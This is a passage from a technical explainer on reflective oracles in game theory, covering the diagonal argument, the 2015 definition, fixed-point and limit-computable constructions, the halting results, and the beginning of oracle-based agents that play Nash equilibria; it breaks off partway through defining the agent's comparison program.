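# Reflective oracles, the grain of truth problem and restrictions on the class of agents

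## Why two agents cannot simply predict each other

A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about the behaviour of computer programs, including programs that consult the device itself. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced it so that an idealised agent could reason about a world containing other agents as capable as itself. An agent here is a decision procedure that chooses actions to maximise its expected utility; in a game it is usually called a player. The device belongs to the foundations of game theory, which studies decisions whose outcome depends on what several parties do. In such decisions, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, an agent takes account of her opponents' deliberations, and they take account of hers. Trying to compute this circular reasoning causes problems, and a very small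 game is enough to produce them.

### Two programs play Matching Pennies

In Matching Pennies, two players choose heads or tails at the same moment. One player, Matcher, wins a dollar if the choices agree, and the other, Mismatcher, wins it if they differ. Fallenstein and colleagues suppose that each player is a deterministic program with unlimited computing time and the other's full source code. Suppose also that each program uses this code to predict the other correctly, and then picks the winning reply.

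A deterministic program that starts from a fixed state has exactly one output, so there are only four cases to check. If both programs output heads, or both output tails, Mismatcher loses. If one outputs heads and the other tails, Matcher loses. But a player that foresaw its opponent's move would have picked the winning side of the coin, so the two programs cannot both be perfect predictors.

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a program. It follows a finite list of instructions for reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape, and it may halt with an output or run for ever. A universal Turing machine takes the description of any other Turing machine as input and simulates it step by step. A probabilistic Turing machine can also flip coins, so it produces each output with some probability. An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can query and that returns 0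 or 1, even where no program could compute the answer.

The difficulty lies in predicting the other agent, not in exchanging source code. Two programs can have access to each other's code, even though each listing would seem to have to contain the other. By Kleene's second recursion theorem, a basic result about programs, a program can obtain and use its own text, and Fallenstein and colleagues point out that the same technique works for a pair of programs.

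### The diagonal argument

Matching Pennies is one instance of a diagonal argument, a proof that a perfect predictor cannot exist because some program asks it for a prediction and does the opposite. In steps:

1. Suppose that a predictor P takes the code of any program that outputs heads or tails, and returns the output that the program will produce.
2. Write a program D that obtains its own code, as Kleene's theorem allows, and passes that code to P.
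3. Let D output tails if P returns heads, and heads if P returns tails.
4. P must return something for D. If it returns heads, D outputs tails; if it returns tails, D outputs heads. P is wrong about D in both cases.
5. So P does not exist.

The argument does not require P to be a program. *Topological truth predicates* (Benya_Fallenstein, 2014) applies it to a toy world whose physics allows oracles that determine the behaviour of any machine with the same kind of oracle. In that world one could build a machine that queries its oracle about itself and outputs heads exactly when the oracle answers tails. The argument therefore still holds if P has unlimited computing power or is a magical device instead of a computer.

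D need not be sophisticated either. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) makes the corresponding point about physical machines, that determinism alone does not prevent a device from acting contrary to a prediction it receives.

The argument uses four premises about the predictor:

- It answers every question, so that it has a definite reply for each program.
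- It always answers correctly.
- It always answers the same way when it gets the same question.
- The programs that it predicts can consult it.

Dropping any one of these assumptions removes the contradiction. A predictor that sometimes gives no answer can give none about D, and one that sometimes errs can err about D. If D has no access to the predictor, step 2 cannot be written. If the predictor may answer at random, it can return heads half the time when asked about D, and D then outputs tails half the time and heads the other half. D still contradicts each reply it receives, so "correct" must now mean that the predictor gets the probability right, which is one half. A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction by randomising in this way.

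### Why running the opponent's code never finishes

Matcher has Mismatcher's code, and a universal machine can run any code, so Matcher could try to do without a special predictor by running Mismatcher's program and responding to its output. This works if Mismatcher does something simpler than simulating its opponent. But if Mismatcher uses the same method, Matcher runs a program that runs Matcher, which runs Mismatcher, and so on. Each simulation starts another before it can return a result, so neither player ever makes a move.

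In *Modeling Rational Players* (1987), the economist Ken Binmore imagined machines that exchange their Gödel numbers (numbers that encode a machine's complete description) before play begins. In a passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote, he says that a universal machine can predict an opposing machine perfectly, but cannot do so and "simultaneously participate in the action of the game". A spectator can run both programs until they halt, if they do halt. Prediction is harder for a player, because its opponent's program needs the player's own move before it can finish.

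Binmore took this to show that perfect rationality is an unattainable ideal. Cubitt and Sugden (2014), in *Common reasoning in games*, start from the similar question of what conclusions players can reach by their own reasoning, but they get positive results by specifying which inferences the players may draw. However, the players cannot establish whether some strategies are rationally permissible, so this approach corresponds to a predictor that may stay silent, in the terms used above.

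How much the regress matters depends on the game. Suppose both players win a dollar when their choices agree, and the rules assign heads to any player whose program never halts. Then a program that simulates its opponent and copies the result always does as well as it can. If the opponent's program halts, the two choices match. If it never halts, neither does the simulation, so both players get heads and still match. In Matching Pennies, no default moves let both players win, because one of them loses at every pair of moves.

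Philosophers met the same regress two decades before Binmore, in a dispute about free choice. Michael Scriven had argued that a person who wants above all to avoid being predicted is unpredictable in principle, because this avoider can duplicate the predictor's calculation and then do something other than what it predicts. The predictor gains nothing by anticipating this and reversing the forecast, since the avoider can duplicate the reversal too. Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, pointed out that the argument assumes both parties can finish their calculations against each other, which they called the Compatibility Premise. But the amount of calculation each party needs depends on how much the other does, and there may be no pair of amounts at which both have done enough.

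If only the predictor finishes, the avoider never learns the forecast and the forecast comes true. If only the avoider finishes, the predictor has to guess. Lewis and Richardson also consider an avoider with no limit on calculation, in which case the predictor can be unlimited too. If either of them ever finished, the other could eventually finish as well, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. So if the premise is false, neither ever finishes, and they are in the same loop as the two simulating programs.

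Lewis and Richardson accept that for any predictor, some avoider defeats it, which is a weaker conclusion than Scriven's. It does not follow that a single avoider defeats every predictor. The diagonal argument also supports only the weaker conclusion, since D consults P, and a different predictor would require a different D. This leaves some room for constructions in which a predictor succeeds on a large and useful set of programs.

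### A stronger oracle moves the problem up a level

The simulating programs get stuck because they cannot determine in advance whether a computation will end. A halting oracle determines whether any given ordinary Turing machine halts. A player with such an oracle can predict any ordinary machine by first checking whether it halts and running it only if it does.

A halting oracle does not help when both players have it. Each player is then a machine with a halting oracle, and as Fallenstein and colleagues note, such an oracle does not in general let its user predict machines of that kind. A stronger oracle could decide whether machines that use the first one halt, but it would not cover players who use the stronger oracle. The diagonal argument therefore applies again at each level, with all four premises in place.

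Benya_Fallenstein describes this layering as the usual way to avoid the contradiction. An oracle answers questions only about worlds that contain no oracles, or strictly weaker ones. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a universally intelligent agent, avoids the contradiction in the same way, so it cannot model an environment that contains another AIXI. Such a hierarchy lets a player predict those below it, but it doesn't let two equal players predict each other, which was the original problem.

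### Mixed strategies and beliefs

Game theory avoids the problem by letting players randomise. A strategy gives the probability of each action after each history of play. A pure strategy puts all the probability on one action after each history, while a mixed strategy may spread it over several. A best response is a strategy that maximises a player's expected utility given the other players' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

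Count a win in Matching Pennies as 1 and a loss as 0, and suppose Mismatcher plays heads with probability 0.6. Matcher then expects 0.6 from heads and 0.4 from tails, so its best response is always to play heads. Mismatcher's best response to that is always to play tails, which gives Matcher a reason to switch to tails, and so on. The players have no reason to switch only when each plays heads with probability 0.5. Each action then has an expected payoff of 0.5, so flipping a coin is as good a reply as any other. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium. A general theorem, on which Benya_Fallenstein relies, guarantees at least one equilibrium in every game with finitely many players and pure strategies, if mixed strategies are allowed.

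The equilibrium is consistent, unlike the four pairs of definite choices, because each player can know the other's strategy exactly (heads with probability one half) without knowing how the coin will land. Lewis and Richardson distinguish this from their avoider's method. Someone who randomises is only as unpredictable as the coin, whereas the avoider was supposed to be unpredictable even in a fully deterministic world.

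In most games a player does not know the other's strategy, and so needs beliefs about that strategy. A prior is the probability that a player gives to each hypothesis before it sees any evidence. Bayes's rule turns the prior into a posterior by multiplying each hypothesis's prior by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescaling the results so that they sum to one.

Suppose Matcher plays repeatedly and assigns prior probability 0.8 to "Mismatcher flips a fair coin" and 0.2 to "Mismatcher always plays heads". Its forecast for heads in the first round is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. Mismatcher then plays heads three times in a row, which has probability 1/8 under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.1 and 0.2, so the posteriors are 1/3 and 2/3, and the forecast for heads rises to 5/6.

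If Mismatcher instead alternates, starting with tails, the first tails rules out "always heads" and the coin hypothesis gets probability 1. Matcher then forecasts 0.5 forever, even though Mismatcher's moves follow a simple pattern. Matcher's prior gave alternation probability zero, and Bayes's rule cannot raise a probability of zero. To exclude such cases, theorists impose the grain of truth condition, which requires each player's prior to give positive probability to the strategies the other players actually use.

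In this example, one could repair the prior by adding the missing pattern, but the repair is much harder when the opponent is also a Bayesian. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) describes how each player must hold beliefs about strategies that presumably depend on the opponents' reasoning about that same player. These beliefs lead to the same regress that stopped the simulating programs.

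### Players as special objects

Equilibrium in mixed strategies removes the contradiction, but Fallenstein and colleagues object to the way classical game theory resolves it. To describe a situation as a game, somebody has to supply an explicit list of all the players. They argue that players in the real world are ordinary physical objects, not fundamentally distinct from rocks or clouds. A classical agent uses the laws of physics to predict where a rolling stone will end up, but when the moving object is another agent, the theory instead assigns it a strategy.

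The problem comes from the ideal of a perfect Bayesian agent, which may be unsure which possible world it is in but is supposed to know everything that happens in each one. Benya_Fallenstein gives the example of a world that is a deterministic cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by fixed rules, where the agent is itself a pattern in the grid. To know everything that happens in that world, the agent would have to know its own next move, and the moves of any other agents in the grid, before it has decided anything.

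The classical treatment also does not explain why a player would randomise. At the equilibrium of Matching Pennies, Matcher's expected payoff is 0.5 whether it flips the coin or always plays heads, so maximising expected utility gives it no reason to flip. Wyeth and colleagues likewise remark that nothing requires Bayesian players to randomise. The existence theorem guarantees that a consistent set of strategies exists, but it does not describe a decision procedure, running inside the world, that would end up using one.

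This hardly matters for much applied work. An economist studying an auction, for example, can list the bidders. It does matter if one asks whether the ideal of a rational agent is coherent for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Fallenstein and colleagues concede that real agents have limited computing resources, but suggest that a model without those limits may still help to show which difficulties come from the limits and which come from the agent not being cleanly separate from its environment. Benya_Fallenstein also cautions that there are many reasons to suspect that Nash equilibria are a poor model of real players.

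The first task is to build agents that model each other. Each agent would treat the others as an ordinary part of its environment and still choose a best response, and any randomness in their play would come from something inside the world. This requires giving up at least one of the four premises, and probably restricting which agents and questions the construction covers. The second task is to judge those restrictions. A predictor that answers the problematic questions at random and works only for certain kinds of agents might be a fair solution to the problem of how two equals can predict each other, or it might solve only an easier problem.

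## Defining and constructing an oracle that answers questions about itself

A predictor that may answer at random escapes the diagonal argument. But we also need a definition of when its random answers are correct, and a proof that a single predictor can satisfy that definition for all programs at once. Fallenstein and colleagues supplied both in 2015. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) showed that an ordinary program can approximate such a predictor.

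### The definition of 2015

The programs are probabilistic Turing machines that can call an oracle O. A program calls O with a query (M, p), where M is a program and p is a rational number between 0 and 1, and O returns 0 or 1. Roughly, the query tests whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. Because M may itself call O, its output probabilities depend on the oracle's answers.

Write P(M = 1) for the probability that M outputs 1 when it runs with O. Fallenstein and colleagues call O reflective if it meets two conditions for every p and for every M that halts with probability one and outputs 0 or 1:

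- If P(M = 1) > p, then O(M, p) returns 1 with probability one.
- If P(M = 1) < p, then O(M, p) returns 0 with probability one.

If P(M = 1) is exactly p, neither condition applies, and the oracle may return 1 with any probability. So if the oracle returns 1, P(M = 1) is at least p, and if it returns 0, P(M = 1) is at most p. Both statements are true when P(M = 1) = p, so neither answer is wrong. But the caller cannot tell "above p" from "exactly p".

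Separate calls are independent random events, even when they name the same program and threshold, so the probability that O(M, p) returns 1 for each query (M, p) describes the oracle completely. Independence also keeps players from using the oracle to learn each other's random choices. If identical calls always agreed and Matcher chose heads or tails by making a certain call, Mismatcher could make the same call, learn Matcher's choice and play the opposite. With independent calls, Mismatcher gets only a fresh sample from the same distribution. Later versions keep this feature. For example, *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) specifies fresh randomness for every call.

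### Three programs that query themselves

The liar is the program M that outputs 1 − O(M, 0.5). It obtains its own code by Kleene's theorem, queries the oracle about itself and does the opposite. Let x be the probability that O(M, 0.5) returns 1. The liar outputs 1 exactly when the oracle returns 0, so P(M = 1) = 1 − x. There are three cases:

- If 1 − x > 0.5, the definition requires x = 1. But then 1 − x = 0, a contradiction.
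- If 1 − x < 0.5, the definition requires x = 0. But then 1 − x = 1, again a contradiction.
- If 1 − x = 0.5, the definition requires nothing, and x = 0.5 is consistent.

So every reflective oracle must answer this query with a fair coin flip. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for the same program by starting from the oracle's answers instead of the program's output.

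If the threshold is 0.3 instead, so that M outputs 1 − O(M, 0.3), the same reasoning rules out every value of 1 − x except 0.3. The oracle must therefore return 1 with probability 0.7, and M outputs 1 with probability 0.3. The definition lets the oracle return 1 with any probability when M's probability of outputting 1 equals the threshold, but here only 0.7 makes the two equal.

A program that makes several calls can force the oracle to answer with an irrational probability. Let M call O(M, 0.5) twice and output 1 exactly when both calls return 0. If each call independently returns 1 with probability x, then P(M = 1) = (1 − x)². This must equal 0.5, so x = 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293. A method that builds the oracle from fractions can only approximate this value.

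The truth-teller is the program M that outputs O(M, 0.5). If the oracle returns 1 with probability x, then P(M = 1) = x. If x is 1, the probability is above the threshold and the oracle correctly returns 1. If x is 0, the oracle correctly returns 0. If x is 0.5, the oracle may randomise, and a fair coin is consistent. No other value is consistent, because a value such as 0.8 is above the threshold and would require the oracle to return 1 with certainty. The definition allows three values of x, so reflective oracles are not unique. Similarly, in games with several equilibria, the oracle determines which one the players reach.

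### Programs that may never halt

The definition so far covers only programs that halt with probability one. An agent that reasons about arbitrary environments will also meet programs that sometimes run for ever, and it cannot in general recognise them in advance. Fallenstein and colleagues therefore strengthen the definition. The oracle must still return 1 if P(M = 1) > p, and it must return 0 if P(M = 0) > 1 − p. For a program that always halts with 0 or 1, the requirement is unchanged.

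Suppose a program N outputs 1 with probability 1/4, outputs 0 with probability 1/4, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must return 1 for every p below 1/4 and 0 for every p above 3/4. For p from 1/4 to 3/4, the conditions do not constrain its answer, because the remaining probability of 1/2 could be assigned to either output.

If the oracle switches from 1 to 0 at a single threshold q, from 1/4 to 3/4, it treats N as a program that outputs 1 with probability q and 0 with probability 1 − q. This assignment of probabilities is the completion of N. A program can find q by binary search. It calls the oracle with p = 1/2, moves to the upper half of the range if the answer is 1 and the lower half if it is 0, and repeats with the midpoint of that half. If a midpoint equals q, the answer may be random, but q is an endpoint of both halves, so the search still converges to it.

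To produce outputs with the completed probabilities, a program draws a random number between 0 and 1, digit by digit, while it narrows the range around q. It outputs 1 once the range lies entirely above the random number, and 0 once the range lies entirely below it. One of these happens with probability one. The program never runs N, so it does not matter that N may fail to halt. Wyeth and colleagues point out that the search uses only N's description.

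Completion separates a reflective oracle from an ordinary deterministic one. In Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, a forecaster averages over all programs that could have generated the data. Kusum explains that, with a deterministic oracle A, the optimal forecaster has probabilities that A can approximate only in the limit. A stronger oracle can compute those probabilities, but it also admits more hypotheses, and it cannot compute the optimal forecaster's probabilities for the larger set. With a reflective oracle, the completed probabilities can be computed using the same oracle that defines them.

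### From truth predicates to step oracles

The idea began in logic, with a function θ that Benya Fallenstein, first author on the 2015 paper, described in November 2014. The function takes two sentences in the language of set theory, extended with a symbol for θ itself, and returns a number from 0 to 1. If the two sentences cannot both be true, θ returns 0 when the first is true and 1 when the second is, and its value is arbitrary when neither is. The sentences must also meet a topological condition, which requires a true sentence to stay true under all sufficiently small changes to θ. A reflective oracle likewise gives definite answers on either side of a boundary and arbitrary ones at the boundary.

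Paul Christiano, later a co-author of the 2015 paper, commented that few people would be able to follow the idea in this form. He instead proposed probabilistic programs with an oracle, an approach he had discussed with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in March 2013 and worked out with Jessica Taylor that April. His oracle returned an approximation to the probability that a program outputs 1. If the program might not halt, the oracle's answer could lie anywhere between the probability that the program outputs 1 and the probability that it does not output 0.

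Taylor's summary of the forum posts, jessicata (2015), in *Forum Digest*, shows that most of the later changes concerned programs that do not halt. In Benya_Fallenstein's first post on oracle machines, the oracle returned 0 for any program that might fail to halt with some oracle. Benya_Fallenstein chose this rule because it also lets programs decide questions about halting, which a planned variant of AIXI seemed to need in order to exclude models of the world that might never halt. To learn whether an ordinary deterministic program T halts, one writes a program that runs T and outputs 1 if T finishes, then queries the oracle about that program with p = 0. The answer is 1 if T halts and 0 if it doesn't. The next version handled programs that output a stream of bits, and it replaced the fixed answer 0 with somewhat arbitrary answers that depend on the probability of not halting. This made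 Solomonoff induction much simpler to formalise. A further post showed that an oracle for single bits is enough if it is asked for the probability of each bit given the bits before it.

Leike and colleagues built this into their definition. Their query has three parts, (T, x, p), where x is an input string such as the history so far. They impose only the two conditions for programs that may not halt. For the program N, an oracle of this kind can give any answer at each p between 1/4 and 3/4, even 0 at 0.4 and 1 at 0.6. There may be no single switching point, and the binary search can end in different places on different runs. Leike and colleagues define the completed probability as the expected end point. If the oracle flips a fair coin at every p from 1/4 to 3/4, the search ends at 1/4 a quarter of the time, at 3/4 another quarter, and in between otherwise, and the completed probability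 is 1/2.

Wyeth and colleagues return to a single switching point for each program and input, and call such an oracle a step reflective oracle. They credit this stricter requirement to the 2015 paper. That paper's two conditions do not include it, but the oracle constructed in its existence proof meets it. All the definitions agree on programs that halt with probability one.

The stricter form also lets Wyeth and colleagues handle programs with more than two possible outputs, such as a player with three actions. The query then also names an output symbol, and each symbol has its own switching point, which must be at least the probability that the program outputs that symbol. The switching points must sum to one. Without this requirement, the oracle could treat a program that never halts as outputting each of three symbols with probability 1. Their version also covers symbols of different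 types, such as a player's actions and observations. The switching points then sum to one within each type, and an output of the wrong type counts as a failure to halt.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

The oracle is hard to construct because its answers to infinitely many queries depend on one another and must all be right together, although no single condition is hard to satisfy.

The liar shows how the proof works. Suppose O(M, 0.5) returns 1 with probability x. The definition then determines which probabilities of returning 1 are allowed. If x is below 0.5, the liar outputs 1 more than half the time, so the oracle must return 1. If x is above 0.5, it must return 0. If x is exactly 0.5, any probability from 0 to 1 is allowed. Plotting the allowed probabilities against x gives a horizontal line at 1, a vertical drop at x = 0.5, and a horizontal line at 0. A reflective answer is a value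 of x that is among its own allowed probabilities, so it lies where the graph meets the diagonal. The liar's graph meets the diagonal once, in the middle of the vertical drop. If the oracle could not randomise at equality, the graph would have a gap there and the liar would have no reflective answer. The truth-teller's graph rises from 0 to 1 instead, and meets the diagonal at 0, 0.5 and 1.

Fallenstein and colleagues extend this to all programs at once. Their guess is an infinite table with two kinds of entries. For every query (M, p), the table holds a probability that the oracle returns 1. For every program M, it also holds a value eval(M), the supposed probability that M outputs 1. They count the state of a program after one step as a program in its own right, so the table includes half-finished computations. Given one table, a response is another table that obeys these rules:

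- The new answer to (M, p) is 1 if the old eval(M) is above p, 0 if it is below p, and anything from 0 to 1 if they are equal.
- If M's first step is deterministic and leads to state N, the new eval(M) is the old eval(N).
- If M's first step is a coin flip or an oracle call, the new eval(M) is the average of the old values for the two possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.
- If M has halted with output 0 or 1, the new eval(M) is that output.

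If a table is one of its own responses, all its entries are consistent. To show that such a table exists, Fallenstein and colleagues use Ky Fan's 1952 infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which is also the usual tool for proving that Nash equilibria exist. Fan's version applies to a space of points that is convex (it contains every weighted average of its points) and compact (roughly, closed and bounded, in a sense suited to infinitely many dimensions). Every point must have a non-empty, closed and convex set of responses. If a sequence of points and a sequence of their responses both converge, the limit of the responses must be a response to the limit of the points.

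These requirements hold for the tables. Every entry is a number from 0 to 1, so the space is convex and compact. The rules either fix an entry or allow a whole interval, so each set of responses is convex, closed and non-empty. For the last requirement, suppose that eval(M) is above p in the limit. Then it is above p from some point in the sequence onwards, so the responses are 1 from that point on and their limit is 1. If eval(M) equals p in the limit, every response is allowed, so the requirement holds.

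Induction on the number of steps shows that eval(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 and at most the probability that M does not output 0, so it works as the switching point for M. The same rules allow a program that never halts to have any completion. At each step of such a program, the rules require only that eval have the same value as after the next step, so any constant from 0 to 1 satisfies them.

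The proof also shows that one can fix the answers to some queries arbitrarily in advance and still find an oracle that is reflective on all the others. If one fixes the truth-teller's answer at 0, 0.5 or 1, the oracle is reflective on that query too, so each of these answers belongs to a complete reflective oracle.

### The liar as a game for three players

Fallenstein and colleagues give a method for finding the oracle on a finite set of queries, while the fixed-point theorem does not show how to find it. The method applies to n queries about programs that each call the oracle at most B times, and only on queries in the same set. From these queries they construct an ordinary game with n(2B + 1) players, who each choose 0 or 1. At any Nash equilibrium, n of the players play 1 with the probabilities that a reflective oracle needs for the n queries.

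For the liar with threshold 0.5, n and B are both 1, which makes three players: a main player, a copy and an auxiliary. Their payoffs are as follows:

- The main player gets 0.5 for playing 0. For playing 1, it gets 1 if the copy plays 0, and nothing if the copy plays 1.
- The copy gets 1 if it plays the same as the auxiliary.
- The auxiliary gets 1 if it plays the same as the main player and differently from the copy.

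The copy's action replaces the oracle call inside the liar. If the copy plays 1 as often as the oracle would return 1, the main player's expected payoff from playing 1 is the probability that the liar outputs 1, which the main player compares with the threshold, 0.5. The copy is needed because a main player that got one minus its own action would receive 0 for playing 1 and 0.5 for playing 0, so it would always play 0.

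Let the main player play 1 with probability x and the copy with probability c. The auxiliary then expects (1 − x)c from playing 0 and x(1 − c) from playing 1. If c were greater than x, the auxiliary would prefer 0 and the copy would match it, making c = 0, which is not greater than x. If c were less than x, the auxiliary would prefer 1 and the copy would match it, making c = 1, which is not less than x. So at equilibrium c = x, and the main player expects 1 − x from playing 1 and 0.5 from playing 0. This is the liar's problem again, with the solution x = 0.5. The auxiliary must also mix equally, because otherwise the copy would prefer one action.

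Replacing the payoff of 0.5 with 0.3 gives the game for the other liar, in which the main player and the copy play 1 with probability 0.7. The program that calls the oracle twice needs two copies, because two independent calls need two players who randomise separately. Each copy has its own auxiliary, so the game has five players. Any algorithm for finding Nash equilibria will find the oracle's answers in such a game, but a finite game covers only finitely many queries.

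### Searching for the whole oracle

Leike and colleagues cover all queries with a search that keeps improving its answers forever. They number the queries, which is possible because every combination of program, input string and rational threshold can be put in one infinite list. At level k, the search uses a partial oracle that answers only the first k queries and uses only multiples of 1/2^k as probabilities.

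The search tests a partial oracle in finite time by running the programs in the first k queries for k steps each. A run ends without output if the program calls the oracle on a query further down the list. The partial oracle's answers are only approximate, so the test leaves a margin. When the listed answer is v, the simulated call returns 1 with probability v − 1/2^k and 0 with probability 1 − v − 1/2^k, with negative values treated as zero. Otherwise the run ends without output. The test can therefore underestimate the probability of an output but can't overestimate it. The partial oracle passes if it returns 1 wherever the estimated probability of output 1 exceeds the threshold p, and 0 wherever the estimated probability of output 0 exceeds 1 − p. Leike and colleagues call such a partial oracle k-partially reflective.

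A partial oracle at level k + 1 extends one at level k if it changes none of the earlier answers by more than 1/2^(k+1). The changes to any answer after level k therefore add up to at most 1/2^k, which is the margin. The proof requires that the estimated probabilities never fall from one level to the next, and the 2016 paper uses a margin half as large, which is too small to guarantee this. Wyeth and colleagues fix the step by using 1/2^k.

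Suppose that the liar with threshold 0.5 is the first query, and count its oracle call and its output as one step each. The first levels then look like this:

| Level | Possible answers | Largest change from the level before | Answers for the liar that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1/2, 1 | – | 0, 1/2, 1 |
| 2 | multiples of 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 |
| 3 | multiples of 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/8, 1/2, 5/8 |
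| 4 | multiples of 1/16 | 1/16 | 7/16, 1/2, 9/16 |

At level 1 the liar cannot finish in time, so the test accepts any answer. (Leike and colleagues mention two possible partial oracles at this level, but their definition gives three values. The proof only requires the number to be finite.) At level 2 the answer 0 fails because the simulated call returns 0 with probability 3/4, so the liar outputs 1 with an estimated probability of 3/4. This exceeds the threshold, so the answer should have been 1. The answer 1/4 passes because the estimate is then exactly 1/2, which does not exceed the threshold. A search that begins with 0 can therefore go on to 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, approaching 1/2 without backtracking.

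Other programs do force the search to go back. Suppose the first query, again with p = 1/2, is about a program that makes no oracle calls and outputs 1 at its fifth step. At levels 1 to 4 every answer passes. At level 5 the test detects that the program outputs 1 with certainty, so the answer must be exactly 1. But an answer that began at 0 can have risen by at most 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 = 15/32, and one that began at 1/2 can have reached only 31/32. When the search runs out of extensions, it returns to an earlier level and tries another partial oracle. Here it has to go back to level 1 and start the answer at 1. If the program had run forever, no level would have ruled out 0 or 1/2, and the search would have kept whichever answer it tried first.

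The search still settles at every level, changing its choice there only finitely many times. Some reflective oracle exists, and rounding its answers to the nearest multiple of 1/2^k at each level k gives an endless chain of partial oracles that all pass. Each partial oracle has only finitely many extensions at the next level, so a branch of the search that contains no endless chain must be finite. The search eventually exhausts any such branch and leaves it.

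On the chain that remains, the changes to each answer shrink by half at every level, so the answers converge. The estimated probabilities rise towards the true ones. If a program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the estimate exceeds p at some level, and the answer is 1 from that level on. Likewise, if it outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the answer is 0 from some level on. The limit is therefore a reflective oracle.

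Leike and colleagues present this as a constructive proof of existence, unlike the 2015 proof, which is non-constructive and uses the axiom of choice. However, the endless chain comes from rounding a reflective oracle that the fixed-point theorem supplies, so the search does not replace the earlier proof. It shows that an ordinary program can compute, in the limit, one of the oracles whose existence the theorem guarantees.

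Wyeth and colleagues adapt the search to step oracles and larger alphabets by adding tests. For each program, input and symbol, the answers must not rise as the threshold p rises, and at most one threshold may have an answer other than 0 or 1. Further tests ensure that the switching points for the different symbols can still sum to one.

### What the oracle cannot compute

Leike and colleagues' oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program produces approximations to each answer that eventually settle, but nothing indicates when they have settled. After four levels, the search in the example above might give 0 as its current answer for a program that outputs 1 one step later.

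No program can remove this uncertainty, because none can compute a reflective oracle's answer probabilities to arbitrary precision. Suppose one could. Then we could write a program T' that estimates, to within 1/3, the probability that O(T', 1/2) returns 1, and outputs 0 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. T' uses no randomness, so it outputs 1 with probability 0 or 1, and the oracle must therefore return 1 with probability exactly 0 or exactly 1. An estimate within 1/3 distinguishes these two cases, so T' would output 0 when the oracle returned 1 and 1 when it returned 0, contradicting the oracle's correctness.

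T' computes the oracle's probability, whereas a program that calls the oracle gets only random samples. Such a program could ask the oracle 1,001 times whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and then output the opposite of the majority answer. By the same argument as for the liar, it must output 1 with probability 1/2, which happens only if each call returns 1 with probability 1/2. The majority answer is then also 1 with probability 1/2. More calls give a better estimate of the oracle's probability but never a certain one, so the program cannot reliably contradict the oracle.

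A related argument shows that reflective oracles cannot, in general, be used as halting oracles. Leike and colleagues suppose that some program T, run with any reflective oracle and given the code of any ordinary program, outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 if that program halts and below 1/2 if it doesn't. A single call to the oracle about T, with threshold 1/2, would then decide halting with certainty. If the oracle is the limit-computable one, a program that can decide halting can also find out when an approximation to the oracle's answer has settled. It checks whether a search for a later change of more than 1/3 would ever halt, and moves to later stages until the search would not. It could therefore compute the oracle's answers to within 1/3, and T' would produce the same contradiction as before.

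Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), contains the same theorem and proof. It remarks that limit-computability may at first seem surprising, since a reflective oracle gives definite answers about what programs output. Leike and colleagues explain that allowing the oracle to randomise removes enough information to make halting undecidable again. The early version from the forum, which returned 0 for programs that might not halt, did not lose this information.

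The halting result rules out a method for deciding halting that works with every reflective oracle. Its proof also covers any particular oracle that is limit-computable, but not all reflective oracles. If a program F never halts on any input, the definition leaves all the answers about F open, and Wyeth and colleagues show that one can choose them in advance and then find a reflective oracle that keeps them. Suppose we set the switching point for F on input r to 1 if the ordinary program with code r halts, and to 0 if it doesn't. A call about F on input r with threshold 1/2 then decides whether that program halts. This oracle is reflective, so by the same proof it cannot be limit-computable.

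The same trick makes any given probability distribution over sequences computable with a suitable reflective oracle. No single oracle does this for all distributions, because there are more distributions than programs. Wyeth and colleagues prove that if an ordinary program can compute a distribution to any precision, then one oracle program produces that distribution with every reflective oracle. They leave open whether any other distributions have this property.

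## Building agents that play a Nash equilibrium in a single game

A reflective oracle compares a program's probability of outputting 1 with a threshold. An agent with two possible actions has to compare their expected utilities, and Fallenstein and colleagues convert this into a comparison that the oracle can make, so the agent consists of a single oracle call. Several such agents can share a world, each as an ordinary part of the others' environment, and together they play a Nash equilibrium.

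### An agent that makes one oracle call

The construction starts from a world program W, which simulates the agent's environment and returns a description of what happened. W can call the oracle, and W runs the agent's program A when the agent acts. In the paper's smallest example, W returns $20 if A outputs 0 and $15 if A outputs 1. If the agent is unsure which world it is in, W first samples a world from the agent's beliefs and then simulates it.

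To choose, the agent needs to know what would happen under each action, including the one it does not take. The counterfactual world, W_A, provides this. It is the same program as W, but with an input in place of the agent's output. In the example, W_A(0) returns $20 and W_A(1) returns $15, whatever the agent does. The only condition relating the two programs is that W must behave like W_A when W_A receives A's actual output.

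This makes the agent a causal decision theorist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, such a theory lets an act affect the probabilities of outcomes only through what the act causes, and ignores what it is merely evidence for. Fallenstein and colleagues imagine a robot that lives in a cellular automaton and evaluates an action by simulating the grid with the output signal of its decision-making part overwritten. The rest of the grid follows its usual rules, so if a machine elsewhere has already predicted the robot's choice, its prediction does not change.

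A table u gives each outcome a rational utility from 0 to 1. (Any finite set of payoffs can be rescaled to this range without changing which action is best.) The agent cannot find the better action by running W_A many times and averaging, because the world may contain other agents that do the same, and the regress would return. Instead, Fallenstein and colleagues define a comparison program E:

E = flip((u(W_A(1)) − u(W_A(0)) + 1) / 2)

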